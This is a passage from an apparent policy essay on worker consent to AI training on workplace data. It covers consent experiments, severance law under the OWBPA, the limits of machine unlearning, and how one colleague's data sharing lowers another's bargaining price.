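The participants also rated how various conditions would change their willingness to contribute, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. Being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw the material scored 6.03 in the AI group and 5.26 in the human group. Receiving credit when someone reused it scored 6.07 and 4.97. One person in the AI group wanted permission that she could revoke at any time, and another wanted a notification whenever anyone used the material. Others preferred to stay anonymous, so credit for them would have to be something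 other than a public name. These ratings are opinions about hypothetical terms, since nobody in the study received more control or credit and then decided again.

Participants could refuse without losing anything, since they earned $10 for about an hour's work whatever they answered and their employers were not involved. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many staff would agree at work, but a useful baseline for judging a real programme. If nearly a quarter of people decline when they are free to, an employer who reports that 99 percent of its staff agreed to something similar should probably ask whether they felt able to refuse. The share who would freely decline could be even higher, because Song and colleagues note that people in a paid study may be more inclined to go along with a request.

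What people know also affects whether they agree. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes an experiment by the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li with 971 people from an online survey platform. A randomly chosen half watched a video explaining that firms can train AI on records of people's behavior, including the participants' own survey answers. The rest watched a similar video that did not mention this. The researchers then offered everyone $10 for the survey data they had already provided. Of those told about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others.

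One video raised refusals by 16 percentage points, which is good evidence for telling people why their data is being collected as well as that it is being collected. New York's monitoring notice omits the purpose. But the participants were selling survey answers for a small sum, and a worker deciding about her voice, with her salary at stake, might react quite differently.

The same economists found that workers think they can control how much of their knowledge their employer sees, for example by documenting less or talking outside monitored channels. A worker who is afraid to refuse a training clause can sign it and keep her best methods to herself. Firms therefore have a selfish reason to care whether consent is real, although withholding knowledge is much harder when a program records every click.

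### The pressure that outsiders miss

Sommers and Bohns's *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019) is about police searches, but its experiments are relevant to anyone judging whether another person felt free to refuse. An experimenter individually asked 103 university students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room. All but three did, and more than half did so without hesitating. Another 100 students in the same laboratory only imagined the request. About 28 percent said they would hand over the phone, and 14 percent said a reasonable person would. The students who faced the real request also felt less free to refuse than the others predicted, averaging 3.3 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

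In a second study, telling people that they could refuse did not significantly reduce the number who complied or make them feel freer. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) later asked people to let an experimenter read the search history on their phones. Of those asked, 92 percent agreed, while 27 percent of those who imagined the request expected to agree. The gap also appeared for requests to search people's bags. It persisted in a more representative sample, even when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

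This is a problem for the view that courts should judge each signature on its circumstances. A judge applying the *Torrez* factors is like the students who imagined the request. She reads the file years later, without the pressure of being asked, and the employee's failure to object may look like a choice. The second study also suggests that telling staff in a consent form that they are free to decline may do little by itself.

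The experiments could understate or overstate the pressure on workers to agree. The experimenter could not dismiss anyone, so a manager's request may be harder to refuse. But students may reasonably trust a university laboratory with their phones, and some may have handed them over happily. They also had to answer immediately, with the person asking standing in front of them, whereas a separation agreement usually allows weeks.

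Sommers and Bohns think people comply because refusing someone is socially difficult, and that ignorance of their rights has little to do with it. If so, a waiting period might help where a notice does not, because a worker who reads the document at home doesn't have to refuse anyone face to face. Mahdi Roghanizad and Bohns found in 2017 that people who asked strangers to fill in a survey were far more successful in person than by email. That supports the idea, but filling in a survey is a trivial favour. Time at home also does not remove a worker's fear of what her manager will do if she refuses.

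### How many sign because they are afraid

The best numbers on fear of the employer come from noncompetes. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) estimates, from a 2014 survey of 11,505 American workers, that 18 percent had a noncompete at the time. Only 10 percent of those who had signed one had tried to negotiate. More than 30 percent first learned of the clause after accepting the job, and 26 percent of that group said they would have reconsidered the offer if they had known earlier. Most (88 percent) said they simply read the clause and signed it, and about 7 percent signed without reading it.

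The researchers also asked people why they had not negotiated, and they could give more than one reason. Fifty-two percent thought the terms were reasonable, 41 percent assumed the employer would not negotiate, and roughly 20 percent feared dismissal or tension with the employer. Asked whether the firm would still have hired them if they had refused, 11 percent said yes, 62 percent said no and 27 percent did not know.

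The 62 percent who thought refusing would have lost them the job are a better measure of pressure than the 20 percent who feared a quarrel, because someone who expects to lose the job by refusing is unlikely to start a quarrel and has little reason to fear one. But they did not necessarily sign unwillingly. A person can believe a term is compulsory and not mind it, and an employer can point out that half were content with the terms.

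How often workers negotiated also varied with when the firm asked. Of those who learned of the clause before accepting the job, 11.6 percent negotiated, compared with 6 percent of those who learned afterwards. When the request came before a promotion or raise, 31 percent did. People bargain more when the firm clearly wants something from them. A firm that announces layoffs and a training programme in the same week, as Meta did, can expect very little bargaining.

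These figures have weaknesses. Between 2 and 23 percent of the people the survey might have reached completed it, depending on how one counts, and they may have been recalling events from years earlier. Starr and colleagues weighted the sample to match the workforce on characteristics such as age and education, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Noncompetes restrict a worker's next job, while a training clause may affect whether her current job continues to exist, so fear could play a larger part in her decision to sign a training clause.

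### Making the clause easy to see

The strongest evidence for any safeguard is about where the clause is printed. For *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with a finance company that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. They randomly assigned different versions of the contract and also varied the pay. Some contracts had no noncompete, and others had one on the seventh page, where the company usually put it. In a third version, the company mentioned the noncompete in its first message, printed it on the first page and asked for a separate signature.

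Workers who received the prominent version were 15 percent less likely to accept the job than those whose offer had no noncompete. A pay cut of $12 an hour had about the same effect. The clause on the seventh page made no detectable difference to acceptance, probably because people did not see it. Half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

Some rules for waivers and digital replicas already require specific or conspicuous wording, and this result supports them. It suggests that many people would sign a training clause buried in a hiring packet even though they would object if they noticed it. The extra signature and the early mention cost little, so a firm can hardly object to the expense.

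However, these recruiters were freelancers, and the first task paid for at most one hour, so they could turn it down and lose very little. A full-time employee with a mortgage might read the same prominent clause, dislike it and still sign. Making a clause prominent helps people who can refuse without losing much, but it doesn't help the engineer facing a compulsory pop-up.

### Waiting and cancelling

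No experiment of this kind appears to exist for the 21 or 45 days that American law gives older workers, or for the 7 days in which they can cancel. The noncompete experiment gives a reason to doubt that the 7 days help. Workers who had signed a noncompete behaved no differently from the others until the company sent an exit message reminding them of their duties. After that, many fewer took work with a competitor. They seem to have taken the clause seriously only once the company raised it, by which time a 7-day right to cancel would usually have expired. Workers who sign a training clause might never get such a reminder, because the company need not write to a former employee when it starts using her recordings.

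Consumer law has a longer record of letting people change their minds after agreeing. Since the 1970s, a federal rule has let American buyers cancel many door-to-door purchases within three business days. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, surveyed businesses that have to offer such rights and reported in 2014 that customers rarely used them. Sellers who explained the right aloud as well as in writing tended to report more cancellations. His evidence came from the sellers, who may not have kept careful count. The rarity of cancellations could mean that few customers regretted the purchase, or that many did but never got round to cancelling.

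A homeowner who cancels an order for encyclopaedias gets her money back, but a worker who cancels a severance agreement normally loses her severance. Cancellations of severance agreements are therefore probably even rarer, whatever workers think of the terms.

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1989, a year before the OWBPA, on large companies' use of age-discrimination waivers in programmes that paid staff to leave. A survey of company practice can show how common the waivers were, but not whether workers decide better with 21 days than with 10, or whether 45 days is enough in a group programme. The court cases do not settle this either, since Malave had the full 21 days and Oubre did not, and both sued.

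Waiting periods could be worthwhile even if few workers use them. Suppose that 95 of 100 workers sign within two days, and the other five use the time to see a lawyer, who finds that three of them have good claims. Most workers gained nothing, but the rule may have been worth having for those three. To measure how much workers use the time, a regulator could ask employers how many days people took to sign and how many later revoked. Any firm that has laid off thousands of people has those dates on file.

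### Who gets advice

Few people get advice when the law leaves it to them. In the noncompete survey, 17 percent had consulted a friend, relative or lawyer before agreeing. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, puts the share who seek legal counsel at one in ten. Most of these workers had no official notice advising them to see a lawyer, so the OWBPA's written recommendation might lead more people to get advice, but the share would have to rise a great deal to include most workers.

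Starr and colleagues found that people who took advice were much more likely to negotiate, but the causation could run the other way. Someone who already intends to bargain has more reason to look for a lawyer, and someone with a good job offer elsewhere has more reason to do both. A British-style rule that requires everyone to get advice removes this self-selection, but it leaves no unadvised group for comparison, so the data still can't show whether advice leads people to negotiate.

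Signing rates may also be the wrong measure, because a good adviser often gets a client a larger payment or a narrower term, and she then signs. British solicitors could supply better evidence fairly easily, since each file contains the employer's first draft and the final agreement. If the two are nearly always identical, advisers are explaining the deal without improving it. British law requires only the explanation, which would still help a client who had misunderstood the draft.

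### What money changes

An extra payment might persuade someone to agree who would otherwise refuse, or compensate her for what she gives up, but there is little evidence for either. Of the people who had watched the video about AI training, 59 percent still sold their survey data for $10. In the noncompete experiment, the researchers found no sign that higher pay made recruiters more willing to accept the clause, since it attracted them to jobs with a noncompete no more than to jobs without one. Cowgill and colleagues caution that firms outside the experiment might still raise wages to make up for a noncompete.

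In the survey, workers who learned of the noncompete before accepting the job earned 9.7 percent more than similar workers without one, while those who learned afterwards earned no detectable premium. The premium could reflect differences between workers that the survey did not capture, and the researchers' checks suggest that it is fragile. If it is real, though, it supports requiring firms to disclose a training clause with the job offer, while the applicant can still ask for something in return.

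Career rewards may matter more than cash to professionals. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a trial, registered in July, at a large consulting firm that invited about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Half of the teams are told that people who take part can earn recognition, better prospects of promotion and intellectual property they can keep if they leave, while the other half get the same invitation without the rewards. The main outcome is whether people sign up, and the trial is due to end in July 2027.

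The researchers also ask whether each person's answer would change with the number of similar colleagues who join. This should help show whether volunteers make it harder for others to refuse, as the Supreme Court feared in *Alamo Foundation*. However, they expect only 10 to 20 percent of staff to respond, and the firm runs the programme and holds the data, so an employee may well suspect that her manager can find out what she chose. If the firm has a limited number of promotions, rewarding those who agree with promotion also penalises those who refuse. A higher sign-up rate in the rewarded teams could reflect either a better offer or greater pressure, and the researchers will need their questions about people's concerns to tell which.

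There is even less evidence on how severance affects whether workers sign. There appears to be no experiment in which a firm varied the sum and recorded who signed. A larger payment would probably produce more signatures, but that alone would not show that workers had signed more freely. Someone with no savings may find a very large sum harder to refuse than a small one, and may also be much better off for accepting it.

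### What a fair price might be

Judging whether a payment is fair requires some idea of what the data is worth. The most useful figure comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and its developer had trained it on past conversations, with attention to what the most successful agents did. Agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

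So the people whose methods were most useful to the tool gained least from it. To see how much money could be involved, suppose a firm employs 5,000 agents at a cost of $40,000 each a year, and the tool raises their output by 15 percent, a gain worth about $30 million a year. Much of that gain comes from the underlying language model, which learned from public text, and from the people who built and installed the tool. If one fifth of it were due to the recorded conversations, that share would be $6 million a year, enough to give $6,000 each to the best 1,000 agents or $1,200 each to all 5,000.

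Every step in that calculation is debatable, especially the one-fifth figure. The firm would say that it already pays good agents a bonus, owns the recordings and takes the risk that the tool fails, while the agents would say that the gain lasts for years but the firm usually offers a single payment. The calculation is still a useful check. An extra week's pay for a perpetual licence looks low against $6,000 a year, as does the roughly $600 per laid-off worker that Google paid for Spirit's data.

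An employer could also value one agent's data by how much worse the tool would be without it. Removing almost any single agent's data would barely affect the tool, because her colleagues handled similar calls. By that measure, the fair price is close to zero for everyone, even though the recordings together may be worth millions. Cullen, Li and Li build their economic model around this problem. One worker's knowledge can partly replace another's, so each person who sells weakens the position of those who have not. Workers in their survey preferred to own and sell their data individually, but in the model they do better by bargaining as a group.

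That result is theoretical, and it assumes that a group can agree on how to divide the money. The best agents might reasonably think they deserve more than an equal share. The result does explain why a worker with a lawyer and 45 days could still get a poor price. She may understand the clause perfectly and have nothing to bargain with, because the firm can use a colleague's recordings instead. A trainer whose own face and voice the firm wants is in a stronger position, since no colleague can supply them.

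### An experiment that would settle it

A mass layoff would be the best place for a proper test. Suppose a firm asks departing staff to license their recorded voices for AI training. Everyone would receive the time and notices the law requires, and the researchers would then divide people at random into four groups:

- a comparison group that gets the firm's standard offer
- a group that also gets a free session with an independent lawyer
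- a group whose severance does not depend on the licence, which has its own separate price
- a group that answers to an outside body, which never tells the firm who refused

Within each group, half would receive a fair clause with named uses and a two-year limit, and half would receive a bad one that never expires and allows resale. Counting signatures alone would be misleading, because a worker who trusts the process may become more willing to sign. A safeguard that helps people choose should reduce signatures on the bad clause more than on the fair one. Six months later, the researchers could ask people what they remember agreeing to and whether they regret it.

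With about 300 people in each of the eight combinations, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall in signing from 80 to 70 percent on a given clause. The total, 2,400 people, is about a third of the number Meta offered separation agreements in 2022 and 2023. Comparing how much each safeguard affects the two clauses would require more people. Few employers would volunteer, since the most likely result would make some of their own terms look bad, so a union or a state labour agency would probably have to insist on the experiment. Even then, it would not cover current employees, who are more afraid of losing their jobs than of losing a payment.

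Existing records could answer part of the question sooner. American workers gain the right to 21 days to consider a severance agreement when they turn 40. Where a firm gives the longer period only to those entitled to it, researchers could compare workers aged 39 and 41 in the same layoff and see who negotiated, refused or went to a lawyer. This comparison would be imperfect because a worker of 41 also has an age claim to give up, and many firms use one form for everyone. New York may allow a better comparison if the governor signs the severance bill. Workers under 40 there would then get the 21 days without gaining a federal age claim, and researchers could compare their agreements with those of similar workers in a neighbouring state.

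## Whether rules for past legal claims fit permission for future AI training

Even if researchers ran those comparisons and found that 21 days and a lawyer help people decide whether to sign a release, the same rules might suit a training clause badly. A release usually ends past claims for a fixed sum, while a training clause permits future use, often with no limit on time or purpose, and nobody knows at signing what that use will be worth. American lawmakers wrote most of their signing rules for releases, so anyone copying them for AI training has to account for this difference.

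### What a worker can know when she signs

Suppose an analyst thinks her employer dismissed her because of her age. A lawyer might put her chance of winning at one in five and the likely award at $60,000, which makes the claim worth roughly $12,000 before costs. The estimate is crude, but it concerns events that have already happened. She knows what her manager told her and what she earned, and with extra time she can find out which of her colleagues the firm kept.

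If the same analyst lets the firm train on her emails, most of the relevant facts lie in the future. The firm may build a search tool that nobody uses, build an agent that does her old job for twenty years, or sell the archive. Even with forty-five days and a lawyer, she can't find out which will happen, and the firm may not know either. Like an investor holding a financial option, the firm can drop the uses that fail and keep the ones that succeed, so its right becomes more valuable as the range of possible outcomes widens. The worker usually gets a single payment, fixed before any of this is known.

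Employers can reasonably reply that a general release also covers claims the signer doesn't know about. Since the Scottish ruling on Technip, a worker in Scotland can even settle a claim that does not exist yet. Employers can also point out that people often sell things whose future value is unknown. A novelist who sells the film rights to a book, for example, can't tell whether anyone will make the film.

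The difference is one of degree, but lawmakers have treated it as important before. American authors can cancel most transfers of copyright after 35 years, and Congress gave them this right partly because nobody can tell what a work is worth until someone has exploited it. The rule does not cover office emails, but it is a useful precedent because it lets the author reconsider once she knows the work's value, instead of giving her more time to decide at the start.

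### What the OWBPA covers and what it could cover by analogy

Read literally, the OWBPA does not cover permission for AI training. Its text, as given in J. J. Keller's *Waiver of Rights or Claims*, applies only to a waiver of "any right or claim under this Act", meaning the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Permission to train a model is not a right under that act, so a firm that puts the permission in a separate document does not have to meet any of the OWBPA's conditions.

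If the firm puts the release of past claims and the permission for AI training in one agreement, the worker gains some unintended protection. Her right to revoke applies to the whole agreement, so revoking it should also cancel the training permission. A firm might argue that the training clause is separate, and courts have not yet had reason to decide the point.

A training clause resembles both a promise of later action, which the EEOC accepts, and a waiver of later claims, which the act forbids. Strictly, it is neither, because the worker gives up no age claim and doesn't promise to do anything. Training a model on company emails is generally lawful, so, as with the promise, the employer is not buying permission to break the law. But as with the waiver, the worker can't judge something that hasn't happened.

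If lawmakers copied the ban on waiving future claims word for word into a statute on AI training, they would invalidate every training clause, because the training always happens after the worker signs. They could instead let a clause cover only emails that exist on the day she signs and only the kinds of model the firm names. A voice model or a sale to another company would then need a new agreement.

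The Code of Federal Regulations offers a second analogy, because it counts material omissions as well as misstatements against a waiver. By the same reasoning, a worker's consent would be weak if the firm already planned to sell the archive when it asked her to sign and didn't tell her. But a firm that first thinks of selling three years later has omitted nothing, because a duty to disclose covers only the plans it has at the time of signing.

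### One correction, from log to successor model

When a worker revokes a release of past legal claims, she regains her claims and the firm keeps its money, so both sides are almost exactly where they started. Revoking permission to train on her work restores both sides this way only if the firm can still remove her material.

Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* why this gets harder over time. In their example, an AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer in financial trouble, and the support worker using it replaces the draft with an approved hardship exception.

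The system logs the original reply, her version and a note of who wrote it. At this point the firm can find the entry and delete it. But backups and caches may hold copies, and a firm that kept no record of them can't be sure it has found them all.

Next, a quality team approves her reply as an example for others, and the firm indexes it so the assistant can look it up for similar requests. The firm can remove the example as long as its records link it to her. Removal is harder if software has blended it with other people's answers into a summary, because no part of the summary is hers alone.

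The firm may also store the two replies as a preference pair, a worse answer and a better one that a model can learn from. The pair is still a separate item that the firm can delete, but deleting it helps only if training hasn't started.

The firm then uses many such pairs to tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) attached to a larger model. Her correction now survives only as a slight change to numbers that her colleagues' corrections also changed. The firm can delete the whole adapter, but it can't remove just her contribution.

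Finally, the firm builds the adapter into its next assistant, or trains a new model on the old model's answers. The new model may never have processed her correction directly. Deleting the log entry, the example, the pair and even the old adapter may leave the new model unchanged.

Deleting logs after ninety days achieves little if the firm has already tuned a model on them. Ekelhart and colleagues want systems to record who supplied each item, for what purpose, and which models the firm later built from it. Current platforms do this only partially. Such records would not remove anything from a model's weights, but they would let the firm tell a departing worker what it can and can't remove.

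European law offers workers only limited help. Ekelhart and colleagues note that the GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, such as when a firm must keep records by law. The right to take one's data elsewhere covers only what the person provided, not what the firm inferred from it.

If a firm used a worker's examples to tune an adapter, and kept the original model and the other training pairs, it can discard the adapter and tune a new one without her examples. This is fairly cheap, while retraining a large model from the beginning is enormously expensive. Whether a worker can really withdraw therefore depends heavily on whether the firm used her material to tune an adapter or to train the large model itself.

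### Whether a trained model can forget

Machine unlearning is the removal of data from a trained model. In the strict sense that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) set out in *Position*, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained on all the training data except the part to be forgotten. They argue that many researchers use the term for something weaker, such as making a model refuse certain questions.

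The weaker version would not satisfy many workers. A model might decline to quote an analyst's emails and still handle difficult clients the way she did, because it learned her method from them. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability. Under the strict definition, unlearning must remove this capability if a model retrained without her emails would lack it. But if her coworkers described the same method in their own emails, the retrained model would have it too, so even perfect unlearning would change almost nothing for her.

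Nobody can yet routinely meet the strict definition in large models. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January, reports that retraining is infeasible in most cases and that the early exact methods generally fail at modern scale. One of those methods splits the data into parts so that the developer has to retrain only the part containing the deleted item. In July, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still described true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

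*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026), the most recent test, from November, compared eleven methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. A good method should make the model forget the chosen data, preserve its other abilities, leave outsiders unable to tell that anything is missing, and give the person who requested the deletion some evidence of it. No method met all four criteria. Four methods met three on a standard set of questions about invented authors.

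The last two aims conflict, because whatever proves the deletion to the worker may also reveal it to a stranger. As evidence of deletion, Tiwary and colleagues propose comparing the original model with the altered one. The provider measures how much less likely the altered model is to produce the deleted text, and checks that it treats other text as before. When a method produces too small a difference, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further until the difference is large enough.

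With this and a second step, the eleven methods matched a retrained model on evidence and secrecy, but not on keeping other abilities. However, the firm computes the evidence itself, and in some cases trains the model to display it. In the second step, the original model drafts each answer, and software rejects drafts that look like deleted material. A worker who withdrew her emails might not expect the model trained on them to still write the answers.

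Deletions may also fail to last. Companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that compression brought back forgotten content in models that had passed a deletion audit. A firm could therefore honestly certify a deletion and later undo it by installing a compressed version of the model.

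A firm can delete data from a trained model exactly if it prepares in advance. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded every step of a training run and later replayed it without a random 5 percent of the examples. The result matched all 2.8 billion values of a separately trained reference model. This method works only if the developer kept the records and a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data to be deleted.

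It can also take a lot of computing, because the replay has to start where the first deleted item appeared. If a worker has just 19 emails scattered at random through the training data, the first will on average appear 5 percent of the way through, and the firm must repeat the other 95 percent. Ten years of emails would mean repeating practically everything. But a firm that expected withdrawals could train on the emails last and then have to repeat only the end.

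### What one worker's consent does to her colleagues

How much a worker's decision is worth also depends on what her colleagues decide. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) works out the size of this effect in a simple model, in which a company buys personal data to predict something about the people who sell it. When two people are alike, data about one also reveals something about the other.

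Their example can be adapted to an office. Suppose Ruth and Carol are analysts who handle difficult clients in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.9 between their methods. Each would want $1,000 to let the firm learn her method completely. Emails are an imperfect record, so one woman's emails alone would remove half of the firm's uncertainty about her method. The firm sets the prices.

If only Ruth agrees, she gives up half her secret, so the firm has to pay her $500. Because Carol works in much the same way, the firm also learns about 40 percent of Carol's method and pays her nothing for it.

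Carol can still refuse, but that would protect only about 22 percentage points of her method, because the firm would know about 40 percent of it from Ruth's emails alone and about 63 percent from both sets. She would therefore accept $222. Once she agrees, the same reasoning lowers Ruth's price to $222. The firm can have both sets for $444, which is less than it would have paid for one. Each woman has lost $627 worth of secrecy for $222, so each is $405 worse off than if both had refused.

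In general the price is v(2 − ρ²)² / [2(4 − ρ²)], where v is what a person would want for the whole secret and ρ is the correlation. If v is $1,000 and the correlation is 0.5, the price would be $408 each, so it falls much less among colleagues who work differently. As more people agree, the price can fall further but never rises.

Suppose the firm offers each woman $300. Ruth should refuse if she expects Carol to refuse, because selling alone would cost her $500, and accept if she expects Carol to accept. Both refusing and both accepting are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The model assumes that the firm gets the outcome it prefers, where both accept. Two people who can talk to each other have a chance of both refusing instead, which is a reason to worry about confidential offers.

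Other economists reach similar conclusions. In the model in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), each sale also weakens the other workers, but the paper adds that individual ownership would at least stop people from hiding what they know. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) compares experts' position to a worldwide prisoner's dilemma. Even if every analyst at one firm refused, analysts elsewhere might agree, and a competitor could sell the resulting agent to Ruth and Carol's employer.

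The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that consent is the wrong tool for effects like these. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relation between people who share some feature. Privacy law mostly deals with the vertical one.

In one of her examples, a former gang member, Adam, willingly uploads photos of his tattoo and labels it as a gang sign. Police use software trained on such photos to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Ben has no say in this, even though Adam's consent is not flawed. In a shorter version of the argument, the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she says the problem remains even if a person gives ideal consent and receives a wage for it.

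Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide how organisations collect and use data, and gives worker data collectives as one example. She warns that many schemes for pooling data rights represent only the people who supply the data, not the people it will be used on. A union at Ruth and Carol's firm would likewise not represent analysts at the next company to install the agent.

One objection to Viljoen's theory is that it lets the group overrule a person who wants to share her data. Viljoen accepts that such conflicts exist. In her example, limiting the collection of pregnancy data would protect some women and frustrate others who want to use a fertility app. She would leave individuals some rights, such as the right not to be singled out from pooled data, but a training presenter who wants to sell her own voice would probably want more.

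The economic argument has limits too. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a sale is efficient when the data is worth more to the buyer than to the people it describes. If complete knowledge of each method were worth $2,000 to the firm, the deal with Ruth and Carol would produce a net gain of about $1,250, but the firm would take all of it plus $810 from the two women. That is a reason to share the money differently, but it doesn't justify stopping the sale.

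Sharing can also help colleagues. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) finds that complete sharing can benefit consumers when each person knows little alone but the pooled data reveals a lot. New support agents are in roughly this position, and they gained most from the assistant trained on their best colleagues' chats. According to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), paying people for their data can speed up their replacement and still leave them better off, because they earn a share of what the AI brings in. A single severance payment does not give workers that share.

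Critics can also object that, by the same argument, an employee would need her colleagues' permission to train an apprentice or write a good manual, since both make them easier to replace, and nobody thinks she does. A model differs mainly in scale, since the firm can copy it to a thousand desks overnight. That seems a good reason to give colleagues some say over terms and price, but a weak reason to let them stop her from selling.

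One consequence favors workers who want to withdraw. If one person's emails add so little, the firm also loses little by leaving them out.

### One offer under every test

A hypothetical case shows how much the tests differ. An American firm with several hundred staff dismisses a 52-year-old analyst. It offers her eight weeks' pay, $12,800, if she releases her claims and lets it train AI models on ten years of her emails. The offer is a single document that meets every condition of the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, including 21 days to decide. She has no union and doesn't see a lawyer. She signs on day 5, the firm starts training on day 8, and she revokes on day 11, one day before the deadline to revoke.

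In the first variation, a 34-year-old colleague gets the same offer, but with no right to revoke, and tries to back out on the same day. In the second, a current employee sees a pop-up asking her to agree to the same training, with no payment and no release. The British, EU and collective rows show what would happen if those rules applied to the same facts.

| Test | Analyst, 52 | Colleague, 34 | Pop-up during the job |
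|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and notice | Firm could train on work emails without her signature, so revoking changes nothing | Same | Valid if she had notice |
| Fixed signing rules (OWBPA) | Agreement never took effect. She keeps her claims and loses the $12,800 | No federal right to revoke, so bound from day 5 and paid | Not covered, because she releases nothing |
| All the circumstances | Terms and time look fair, so she would probably be bound if the OWBPA did not let her revoke | Probably bound | Pressure is plain, but a harsh term is hard to show for emails the firm owns |
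| Independent adviser (Britain) | Release of statutory claims invalid. Training clause may survive | Same | Not covered |
| Freely given consent (EU) | Probably invalid, because severance depended on it | Same | Probably invalid, unless refusing is safe |
| Collective agreement | Her signature is not enough | Same | Same |

The analyst has used her right to revoke correctly and on time but has gained little. She has her age claim back, which may be worth something, but she has no severance, and the firm has a model that it began training on her emails four days before her time to revoke ran out. Since the firm owns the work emails, she would struggle to show that it took anything from her, except perhaps where personal messages were mixed in.

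She may have wanted to keep the money and withdraw only the emails. Under the American rules, she had to accept or reject the whole document. Under the EU standard, she could withdraw consent to the training alone, and if the firm then took back her severance, that would suggest she had never been free to refuse. But if her consent was valid, withdrawing it on day 11 would not make the three days of earlier training unlawful.

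Lawmakers could easily prevent the premature start by forbidding training until the time to revoke has passed, which would have delayed this firm until day 13. That rule would not help someone who wants to withdraw three years later. Since companies replace models often, a firm might promise to leave her emails out of the next version. But her emails could still influence that version if the firm trained it on the old one's answers.

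Even if the analyst's entire mailbox were deleted, her colleagues would still have most of her emails, and their replies often quote her. If those colleagues agreed to the training, the firm can use the copies. A clause that lets her withdraw "her emails" should therefore state whether it covers the copies in other people's mailboxes.

Because the offer was a single sum, it would also be hard for her or a judge to tell how much of it was for the training clause. If the firm normally gives seven weeks' pay for a release alone, it paid one week's, $1,600, for the clause, or $160 for each year of emails. If it normally gives eight, it paid nothing for the clause.

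The 34-year-old, by contrast, has the $12,800 but can't get out of the agreement. Federal law protects only the older woman because only she has an age claim, but both women's emails are equally useful for training. If anything, the younger woman has more at stake, since she may have to compete with the agent for another thirty years.

A worker asked for consent through a pop-up while still employed gets the least protection, because the rules for releases of past legal claims do not cover her. A firm could avoid those rules by asking its staff for consent before dismissing them.
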